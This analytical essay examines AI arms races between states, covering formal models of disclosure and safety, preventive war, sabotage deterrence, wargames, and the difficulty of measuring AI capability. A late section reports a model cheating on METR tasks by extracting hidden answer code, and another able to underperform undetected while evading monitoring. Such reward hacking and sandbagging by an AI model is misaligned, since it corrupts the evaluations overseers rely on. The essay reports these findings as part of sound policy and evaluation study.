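The London conference shows that a monopoly on a very powerful weapon does not always bring concessions. One case cannot show how often a monopoly fails to bring them, and this one is a poor test because Byrnes never made an explicit threat, the Soviet Union already had spies inside the project, and the two governments had been allies until a few weeks before.

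Byrnes's failure does not show that Bohr was right. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal, and Truman never made the offer Stimson recommended, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. The timing also weakens the argument that pressure drove Stalin to build a bomb, because Soviet work began before the United States had a bomb to threaten him with. He would probably have wanted his own even if Roosevelt had spoken to him in 1944.

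Early disclosure could even have sped up the race. Beria suspected that some of his spies' intelligence was disinformation, and the Soviet programme stayed small until Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. If Roosevelt had officially told Stalin about the bomb, Stalin might have expanded the programme a year earlier. Stalin would also have had to trust Roosevelt's successors to keep any promise, and Roosevelt died in April 1945. In the five-year example, B needed to be 92 per cent sure that A would keep its promise, and it is hard to be that sure when A's leader may soon change.

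The better argument for Bohr's proposal is that it would have given away little. Stalin already knew about the project, so a general statement about the bomb and an offer of talks would have revealed few technical details that his spies could not obtain. Even a small chance of an agreement might have justified that disclosure. But an agreement would have required inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and that requirement was an obstacle for the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, in 1946.

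## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

The history of the atomic bomb cannot settle whether openness makes a race safer, but formal models can at least show what the answer depends on. They also introduce a danger other than war, which is that a government in a hurry may deploy a system before making it safe. The resulting disaster may hurt every country, including the winner.

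*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a technology and compares the risk of disaster when they know more or less about each other's capabilities.

### How the model works

Each state starts with a capability *x*, which represents its researchers, money and existing knowledge. Each state's *x* is drawn independently from between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each state then picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Work on safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

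A state gets 1 if it wins and its technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival wins and its technology works, the state gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. With enmity of 0.9, losing the race is almost as bad as a disaster. States can have high enmity without hating each other, for example if both believe the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

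The better performer does not always win. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *d*, a logistic contest function gives its chance of winning:

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*md*</sup>)

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. (In the section on leverage, *m* was the chance of replacing a capability.) A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. States therefore gain more by cutting safety in a more decisive race.

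Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the states know. With no information, a state does not even know its own capability, perhaps because its researchers cannot tell whether their resources bring them closer to the technology. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, both states know both capabilities.

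### When the slightest lead decides the race

The logic is easiest to follow when decisiveness is infinite, so that the better performer always wins. Suppose A and B both know that A is ahead by a gap Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake only by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, and it would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If B lets A win, it expects (1 − η)*s*. B is content to lose as long as

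*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − η)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/η.

A chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt B to overtake. That level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, A's safety is about 0.11 and the risk of disaster is about 0.89. A gap of 0.5 lowers the risk to about 0.44. If the gap is 0.9 or more, B gives up and A can make its system completely safe.

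When A knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust its safety to the gap in capability. It then chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), again capped at 1. A strong state can choose more safety because it will probably win anyway. A weak state wins only if its rival is weaker still, so it cuts safety to improve its chances.

The table compares the risk of disaster for several pairs of states, with enmity of 0.9.

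| A's capability | B's capability | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Public information makes the race much safer when the two states are far apart in capability and much more dangerous when they are close. In this example, it lowers the risk only if B has less than about 53 per cent of A's capability. A government deciding whether to propose mutual disclosure usually cannot tell whether its rival is that far behind, since that is what the disclosure would reveal.

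### Learning only one's own strength

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk of disaster is never lower with private information than with no information. For example, when μ is 1.44 (the value in their main plot), enmity is 0.9 and decisiveness is infinite, states with no information all choose a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 0.20. When each state knows only its own capability, the average risk rises to about 0.49.

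Weak states are the main cause of this increase, but even the strongest possible state chooses safety of only 0.76. This is because capable states now use part of their extra capability for safety, which brings the states' performances closer together. Performances span a range of 1.44 with no information, but only about 0.68 with private information. A state that gives up a little safety can therefore overtake about twice as many of its possible rivals.

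A government cannot easily use this result, because it can hardly choose not to know its own strength. But the result suggests that governments uncertain of their own strength are not necessarily more reckless.

### Where the order flips

Whether public information is safer than private information depends partly on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6, above which private information is safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the article, gave average safety levels for *m* = 4 and *m* = 7. The table converts these levels into risks of disaster and adds two values calculated from the model's equations.

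| Decisiveness (*m*) | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 20 | at most 0.49 | about 0.55 |
| Infinite | 0.49 | 0.49 |

(The draft gives enmity as 0.2 for its two averages, but they fit the plot's value of 0.9.)

When a race is less decisive, a laggard is more likely to win, so it takes more risks. But both states also gain less by cutting safety, so they cut it less. With public information, this second effect matters most when the two states are equally capable. The model's equations then give each state a safety of 2/(η*m*), capped at 1, where η is enmity and *m* is decisiveness. With enmity of 0.9, safety is zero in an infinitely decisive race, 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.56 when *m* is 4. With private information, a weak state cannot tell whether it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks, and safety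 rises more slowly as decisiveness falls.

In this example, decisiveness affects the risk more than the choice between private and public information does. As *m* goes from 4 to 7, the risk rises by 8 percentage points with private information and 16 with public information. Switching between the two kinds of information changes the risk by about 5 points when *m* is 4 and by less than 3 when *m* is 7.

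### The earlier model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already studied infinitely decisive races between any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But they found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is below its maximum and μ is low. A low μ means that teams differ little in capability compared with what they can gain by cutting safety.

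Their formulas give these risks for two teams with enmity of 0.9.

| Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

When μ is high and information is private, the winner takes serious risks only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of μ. When information is public, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to μ. High decisiveness therefore makes public information more dangerous only if capability also varies enough between the competitors.

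The journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a condition for when public information is riskier in this limit, but the condition appears to be wrong. With enmity of 0.9, it requires μ to exceed 2.84, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a threshold of about 1.44. The article also omits the draft's proposition that no information is never riskier than public information, which the draft supported only with simulations for a few extreme values.

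More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, and μ still at 1.44, the risk rises to 0.68 with no information, 0.74 with private information and 0.73 with public information. Knowing rivals' capabilities then makes little difference, because the race is very dangerous in all three cases.

In these calculations only the winner can cause a disaster, but a state that is losing an AI race could cause one too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states cut safety further when the loser's safety also matters, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the risk of disaster in the infinitely decisive race with no information and μ = 1.44 rises from 0.20 to 0.56.

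### Missiles, satellites and hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases, but they overstate how well these cases support it. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself far behind and give way. The US Air Force did estimate that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union only 4.

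According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans behaved like a weak state with private information, and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race. Honest disclosure would have told American leaders that they were ahead, and the model predicts that they would then have relaxed. But they learned this in 1961 and still built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The model also concerns how much care a state takes with a new technology, not how many missiles it builds. The case is better evidence that a bluff meant to win concessions can provoke a rival to arm.

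The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, fits the model better. Each government knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch he gave new priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. A test failed in December, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. Evidence that a rival was slightly ahead clearly made the United States hurry. It is harder to say whether this made the programme less safe, and national prestige may have mattered as much as any calculation about the gap.

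Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik as a case of a small, public capability gap and the missile race as a case of a large, hidden one. Yet both involved the same two governments in the same month. Someone who did not already know how the Americans reacted would have had trouble deciding which case fit which description.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far South Africa had come. They class this as a small gap with a capable leader, but the adversaries they discuss are the two superpowers, and South Africa was far behind both and was not racing either to invent the bomb. Secrecy may have spared it harsher international punishment, though the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. The case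 provides little evidence about whether close competitors cut safety.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been cited as an example of a large, public gap in capability, with states such as Argentina and Brazil staying out of a race they know they would lose. But these states also receive civilian nuclear technology and would face punishment for building weapons, so their restraint may owe more to the treaty's rewards and penalties than to knowledge of the gap.

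### Is AI a decisive race?

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident researchers are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

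In the draft, Emery and colleagues contrast two possibilities for AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by training familiar kinds of models with more computing power, a small lead in chips may decide the race. If they still need an idea that nobody has had, a weaker competitor may find it first. Both could be true at different times, since developers may need luck to find the right method but mainly money and chips to scale it up. In that case, public information would be safer early in the race than near the end. That supports early disclosure, which Bohr favoured, although governments would know least about the race at that stage.

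A race can be decisive even if the winner gains little. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that rivals may steal an AI capability or discover it independently, so the winner may not remain the only state that has it. In the model, this lowers enmity rather than decisiveness, because a state loses less by coming second. With infinite decisiveness and a public gap of 0.5, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 0.44 to zero.

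Disclosure could also raise enmity. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes governments know it could be militarily decisive. A government that did not believe this would have less reason to race. If A's demonstration convinced B that superintelligence could be decisive, B's enmity might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the same gap of 0.5 would no longer be safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold enmity fixed when they compare private with public information, so their comparison leaves out this effect.

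### What the model leaves out

States in the model choose neither their capabilities nor what to disclose, whereas Meirowitz and Sartori explain secrets as the result of decisions to arm. If states could choose what to disclose, the stronger one might have little reason to favour openness. With infinite decisiveness, μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, a state with capability 1.2 expects a payoff of about 0.54 with private information and 0.52 with public information. A state with capability 0.3 expects about 0.07 with private information and 0.08 with public information. These differences are too small to persuade either government to accept inspections it disliked for other reasons.

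The model also leaves out espionage, so disclosure never helps a rival catch up. If A's disclosure helped B narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk in an infinitely decisive race would rise from 0.44 to 0.89. Disclosure that reassures B about the size of the gap can therefore be dangerous if it also shows B how to close it.

The states make their choices once, so they cannot agree to slow down and then watch whether the other complies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing, but a pause is harder to sustain if a competitor can race in secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms, in which hidden capabilities make a pause harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains how this can happen when rivals observe a firm's internal progress only once it deploys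 the result. The longer the firm can wait to deploy, the larger the lead it can build before others respond, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement. Knowledge of a rival's progress may therefore be more valuable for keeping an agreement than in a race without one. These are models of firms, but a government with a secret laboratory would face a similar temptation to break an agreement.

A laggard may also behave differently if it can deploy its own system before the race is over. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models this choice, finds that a laggard holds back unless it catches up, if it is not very capable or the competitors are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. So a very hostile rival that learned it was far behind might take more risks instead of giving up.

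Finally, Emery-Xu and colleagues leave war out of their model. In the model, the race is safest when both governments learn that one is far ahead, because the other then stops competing. But in the five-year example, B attacked because it knew that A was about to become much stronger. The same disclosure could therefore avert an accident but lead to a preventive war.

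## Whether rivals would strike, race or wait

B attacked in the five-year example because it knew that A's chance of winning would jump from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first year. The speed of the change mattered as much as its size. If A's chance instead rose by 0.075 a year and reached 0.8 only in the fifth year, B would still expect 240 from fighting at once. But by waiting, B could get up to 100 from A in the first year and then expect 400 × 0.425 − 10 = 160 from a war in the second. The total of up to 260 is more than 240, so the two could reach a deal, as they could in every later year.

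*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) argues that a shift in power leads to war when it is so large and rapid that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in time. A government that expects AI to strengthen its rival gradually therefore has much less reason to attack than one that expects a sudden jump. One reader of *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* commented that other governments will probably see even superintelligence as a harmless commercial product, with military uses that emerge slowly.

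### What doubt changes

B is rarely sure that the leap will come. Let *h* be its estimate of the chance that A's programme succeeds within the year. If the programme fails, a war in the second year is still worth 190 to B. Waiting is then worth up to

100 + 70*h* + 190(1 − *h*) = 290 − 120*h*,

so B attacks if *h* is above about 42 per cent. If success would give A a decisive strategic advantage and leave B with nothing, B attacks above about 26 per cent. Informed guesses about AI fall on both sides of that line. The author of *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. Another reader, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance below 10 per cent.

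The model so far takes A's programme as given, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) treats it as A's choice. If B can see the programme and would attack it, A does better not to start, because it would get 240 from the war, minus the cost of the programme, instead of 250 from an even split every year. The threat of war therefore deters A from starting a programme, and B has no reason to attack. War can still happen when B might miss a programme. If A denies having one and offers only the usual even split, B attacks once it thinks there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that A is lying. This threshold is far below 42 per cent because A cannot compensate B for a programme it says does not exist. B may therefore attack a state that has no programme, which Debs and Monteiro illustrate with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

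*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a rival that observes a nuclear programme imperfectly over time. The rival's decision to attack then depends more on how soon it thinks the programme will succeed than on the fact that one exists. In the five-year example, if B knows that A cannot finish before the end of the third year, B gains nothing by attacking in the first. It can accept an even split for two years and attack in the third, which brings it the same 240. If the programme fails in the meantime, B avoids the war.

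Governments can use satellite images to find an AI data centre and roughly estimate its capacity, but not to see which algorithms run inside. If governments A and B are rivals, B may know for certain that A has an AI programme and have almost no idea how close it is to success. A could calm B by proving that success is years away, but if it is only months away, the completion date may be the most dangerous thing A could disclose.

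### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an option short of war, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI, by means that could range from covert operations to spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the bid. The paper compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds.

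Whether this can work depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose two nuclear rivals, A and B, share a prize worth 500 over five years (the numbers are illustrative). Each would lose 1,000 in a war, so neither would start one on purpose. Without a bid, each gets 250. If A's bid succeeds, A takes everything from the second year on, and B keeps only the 50 it got in the first. B can sabotage the bid, but A may respond by going to war, which would leave each side with −750. The table assumes that the bid is certain to succeed unless sabotaged.

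| Chance that sabotage works | Risk of war needed to deter A | Highest risk of war B will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 11% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% |

When sabotage is very reliable, B is willing to use it over a wide range of risks of war, and A has little to gain by making a bid. In the bottom row, B would sabotage the bid only if the risk of war were so low that A would go ahead anyway. The values in the two columns are equal when sabotage works about 44 per cent of the time, and below that point the threat of sabotage cannot deter A.

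Whether A is deterred also depends on what B knows. Suppose sabotage works half the time, and B thinks A's bid has only a 30 per cent chance of succeeding even if nobody interferes. B will then accept only about a 3 per cent risk of war, which is too little to deter A if A is confident of success. For MAIM to work, B has to notice the bid in time, judge that it is serious, find out where it is running, and check afterwards whether the damage was enough. A also has to know that B can do all this. A government that is content with the balance of power would want its programme to be visible, while one that hopes to upset the balance would hide its programme.

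*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, finds the threat not credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons. That would put the two countries near the bottom row. Conventional attacks on data centres are possible, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But stopping a great power's whole programme would take much more than damaging a few buildings, and a copy of the model may survive elsewhere.

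IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* questions an earlier premise, that China would have a reason to run these risks. China would have one only if it expected to be almost totally disempowered once the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). Developing ASI first would not guarantee that outcome. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, Beijing has little to fear from reaching ASI a week later.

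Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme into protecting it, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection and reassurance conflict over disclosure, because hiding a facility protects it but openness is one of the main ways to reassure. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour exercises whose players included former federal officials. When AI infrastructure was attacked, the players struggled to establish who was responsible and decide on a response in time for it to be useful. The organisers had written the attacks into the scenario as Chinese, so the exercises are not evidence that China would attack.

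### How likely is an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the case for racing to superintelligence should also expect the race to risk war. If the first state to build superintelligence will be able to overcome a nuclear deterrent, its rivals have to treat the project as a threat to their survival. A state could escape this danger only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project that large. They also think that cyber and conventional weapons could make an attack more likely, because a government might hope to keep an attack with them limited.

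Their argument works only if the rival observes that the project exists and roughly how far ahead it is. A rival can keep racing if it thinks the race is close, but not if it has proof that it is hopelessly behind.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The running example gives some support to the second finding. B gained 70, compared with waiting, when it attacked to stop A's rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If A already has 0.8 and learns that B will catch up next year and return A to 0.5, war is worth 390 to A and waiting is worth at most 290, so A gains at least 100 by attacking.

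A, the leading state, also has better evidence when deciding whether to attack. It has seen what its own system can do, while a laggard has to attack based on a forecast. A needs to observe how soon B will catch up. This reverses the usual advice about disclosure, because B may have the most to fear from showing its progress.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Katzke and Futerman ask what governments would do if they were convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, and most governments may never be convinced. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that if belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, people who explain the technology to political leaders may be adding to the danger. Clark thinks the obvious reply, that keeping leaders ignorant would be crazy, does not settle the matter.

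Some American analysts already discuss attacking first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the US government to rehearse when and how it would try to block a Chinese AGI project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, wrote that Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as evidence that the Americans are considering an attack, even though it is one analyst's proposal and not government policy.

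Frelinger and Mueller would rather the United States prepare to live through the transition, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that treating the competition as winner-takes-all makes governments behave unpredictably. A country that can withstand a surprise has less need to know exactly what its rival is building, so it is better able to wait.

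### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) works through a sequence of games between the United States and China, adding one complication at a time. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Root's own. In the first game, each state either cooperates or competes, and competing includes sabotage. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

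| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A competes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by competing, and the same goes for B. So both compete and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Root's first result, that cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

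Root then adds "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in AGI might produce. In this version, a state that competes while its rival cooperates gets 10, and the rival gets −10. The equilibrium stays the same, but trusting the other side becomes much more dangerous.

Repeating a game usually helps cooperation, because a state that cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, states can keep cooperating in the first game as long as each gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one. With wonder weapons, the weight has to be at least 78 per cent. A wonder weapon could also end the contest, and the chance that there will be no next round lowers the weight a state gives it. This may be why Root lists repetition among the factors that make competition worse. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds a related problem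 in a separate model. As states come to believe AGI is near, they have less time to punish cheating, so even good verification restrains them less.

A state may strike pre-emptively if it fears that its rival is about to attack. Suppose its payoff is 0 if it strikes first, −10 if its rival does, and 1 if neither strikes and they keep competing. It then does better to strike once it puts the chance of an attack above about 9 per cent. The rival makes the same calculation, and each side's preparations raise the other's estimate of that chance.

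Root's last extension adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose each state that competes imposes a loss of *D* on both. With the wonder-weapon payoffs, both still compete if *D* is below 7. If *D* is above 11, each does better to cooperate whatever the other does. If *D* is between 7 and 11, each wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this middle case a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence.

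*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2025) describes another RAND model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, with a similar distinction. Two states will race if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both think the risks are greater, they can cooperate, provided they can share information and check on each other.

Governments would need to disclose something different here. Proof of a strong system raises the prize for winning, while evidence that the system nearly escaped its developers' control raises *D* and can do so without helping the rival much. But the answer depends almost entirely on how large *D* is, which none of these games can show.

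### What players did in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

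Theft of algorithmic secrets or the trained parameters of AI models was one of the most common events in the games. Players used cyber operations widely, mostly to spy. Teams often deceived each other, even when they had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When the race split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. When players used force earlier in the games, it was mostly over Taiwan. Cutting the supply of chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

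The late attacks fit Bas and Coe's account, since players struck when the rival seemed about to succeed, not when they first learned of its programme. The thefts are a response that the war models leave out. A rival that can steal the leader's model has less reason to attack or give up. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried about war and came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies.

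All this is weak evidence about governments. The findings are what the three lead facilitators recalled when an independent party questioned them systematically, not a count of what happened in each game. The designers built the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and a peaceful, uneventful decade would have served that purpose poorly. Players also had trouble with their roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and playing China's leaders must be harder.

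An essay in War on the Rocks makes similar complaints about wargames in general. Organisers can rarely run a game often enough to separate the effects of different variables, and games push players towards action more than real life does. A player who bombs a data centre doesn't face the real consequences. This bias would inflate the finding about military force most. It could also inflate the finding about theft, but real governments spy routinely, so that finding is more believable.

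RAND's exercises come closer to officials' decisions. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised on an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which need not mean an attack but would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants given the same scenario thus reached different conclusions because they held different beliefs about AGI, as Clark's dilemma would suggest.

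Breakwater, a newer game, focuses on when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game. More rounds could show which beliefs lead players to strike. But when Americans play the Chinese side, a game can only test how Americans expect Beijing to act.

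## Whether a government can know how powerful its own AI is

Most of the examples so far assume that A knows its own chance of winning. The Americans learned the atomic bomb's yield in one morning, but a government cannot learn as much about an AI system from any single test. A model may do far better with different tools than it did in the test. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to the model's effect on a war. And the company that built the model may know things about it that the government does not.

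### Test scores and better tools

OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, although the model itself had not changed.

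OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found an even larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results for OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses, one of which uses memory features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
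| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points more with the memory features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. A government that wants to know what a model could do in a war is more interested in the score with the memory features, and it can't rule out that someone will build a better harness next month.

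A low score on a capability test may mean only that the testers have not found the right tools. A rival that stole the model and found those tools first would know more about the model than its owner did.

Rivals can also overestimate a model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. An intelligence analyst who trusted that comparison would have seen a nearly thirteenfold improvement, but with the standard harness for both models, the improvement was eightfold.

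### When the model cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

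When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

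The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, so the choice of scoring rule made as much difference as a year and a half of progress. It also determined whether Sol was ahead of Anthropic's models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would have put it far ahead.

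METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring honest software work, but it could mislead a government interested in a model's hacking ability. Under this rule, a model that breaks into the testing system to find the answers fails the task, even though it has demonstrated a skill that an intelligence agency would value.

Scores can also be too low because a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

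METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities on its own scale. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. Twenty-five days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had.

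The existing test ExploitBench was of limited use in settling the question. It tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability, and OpenAI worried that the model had encountered some of the flaws during training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser and, starting with an ordinary user's rights, gained full control of the operating system.

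These results are much more informative than a benchmark score, but they cover only the targets OpenAI chose. They do not show how Astra would perform against a particular government's networks while people were defending them.

OpenAI told the public about its doubts before resolving them. This gave defenders an early warning, which was one of OpenAI's aims. It also gave a rival government the chance to begin preparing countermeasures 25 days before OpenAI decided whether the capability existed.

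### From a task to a military effect

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military can absorb and use it. He compared the problem to offering a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, spoke of "massive uncertainty" among decision-makers, who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought that leaders had enough information but did not really believe it. If so, better test results might not change their minds.

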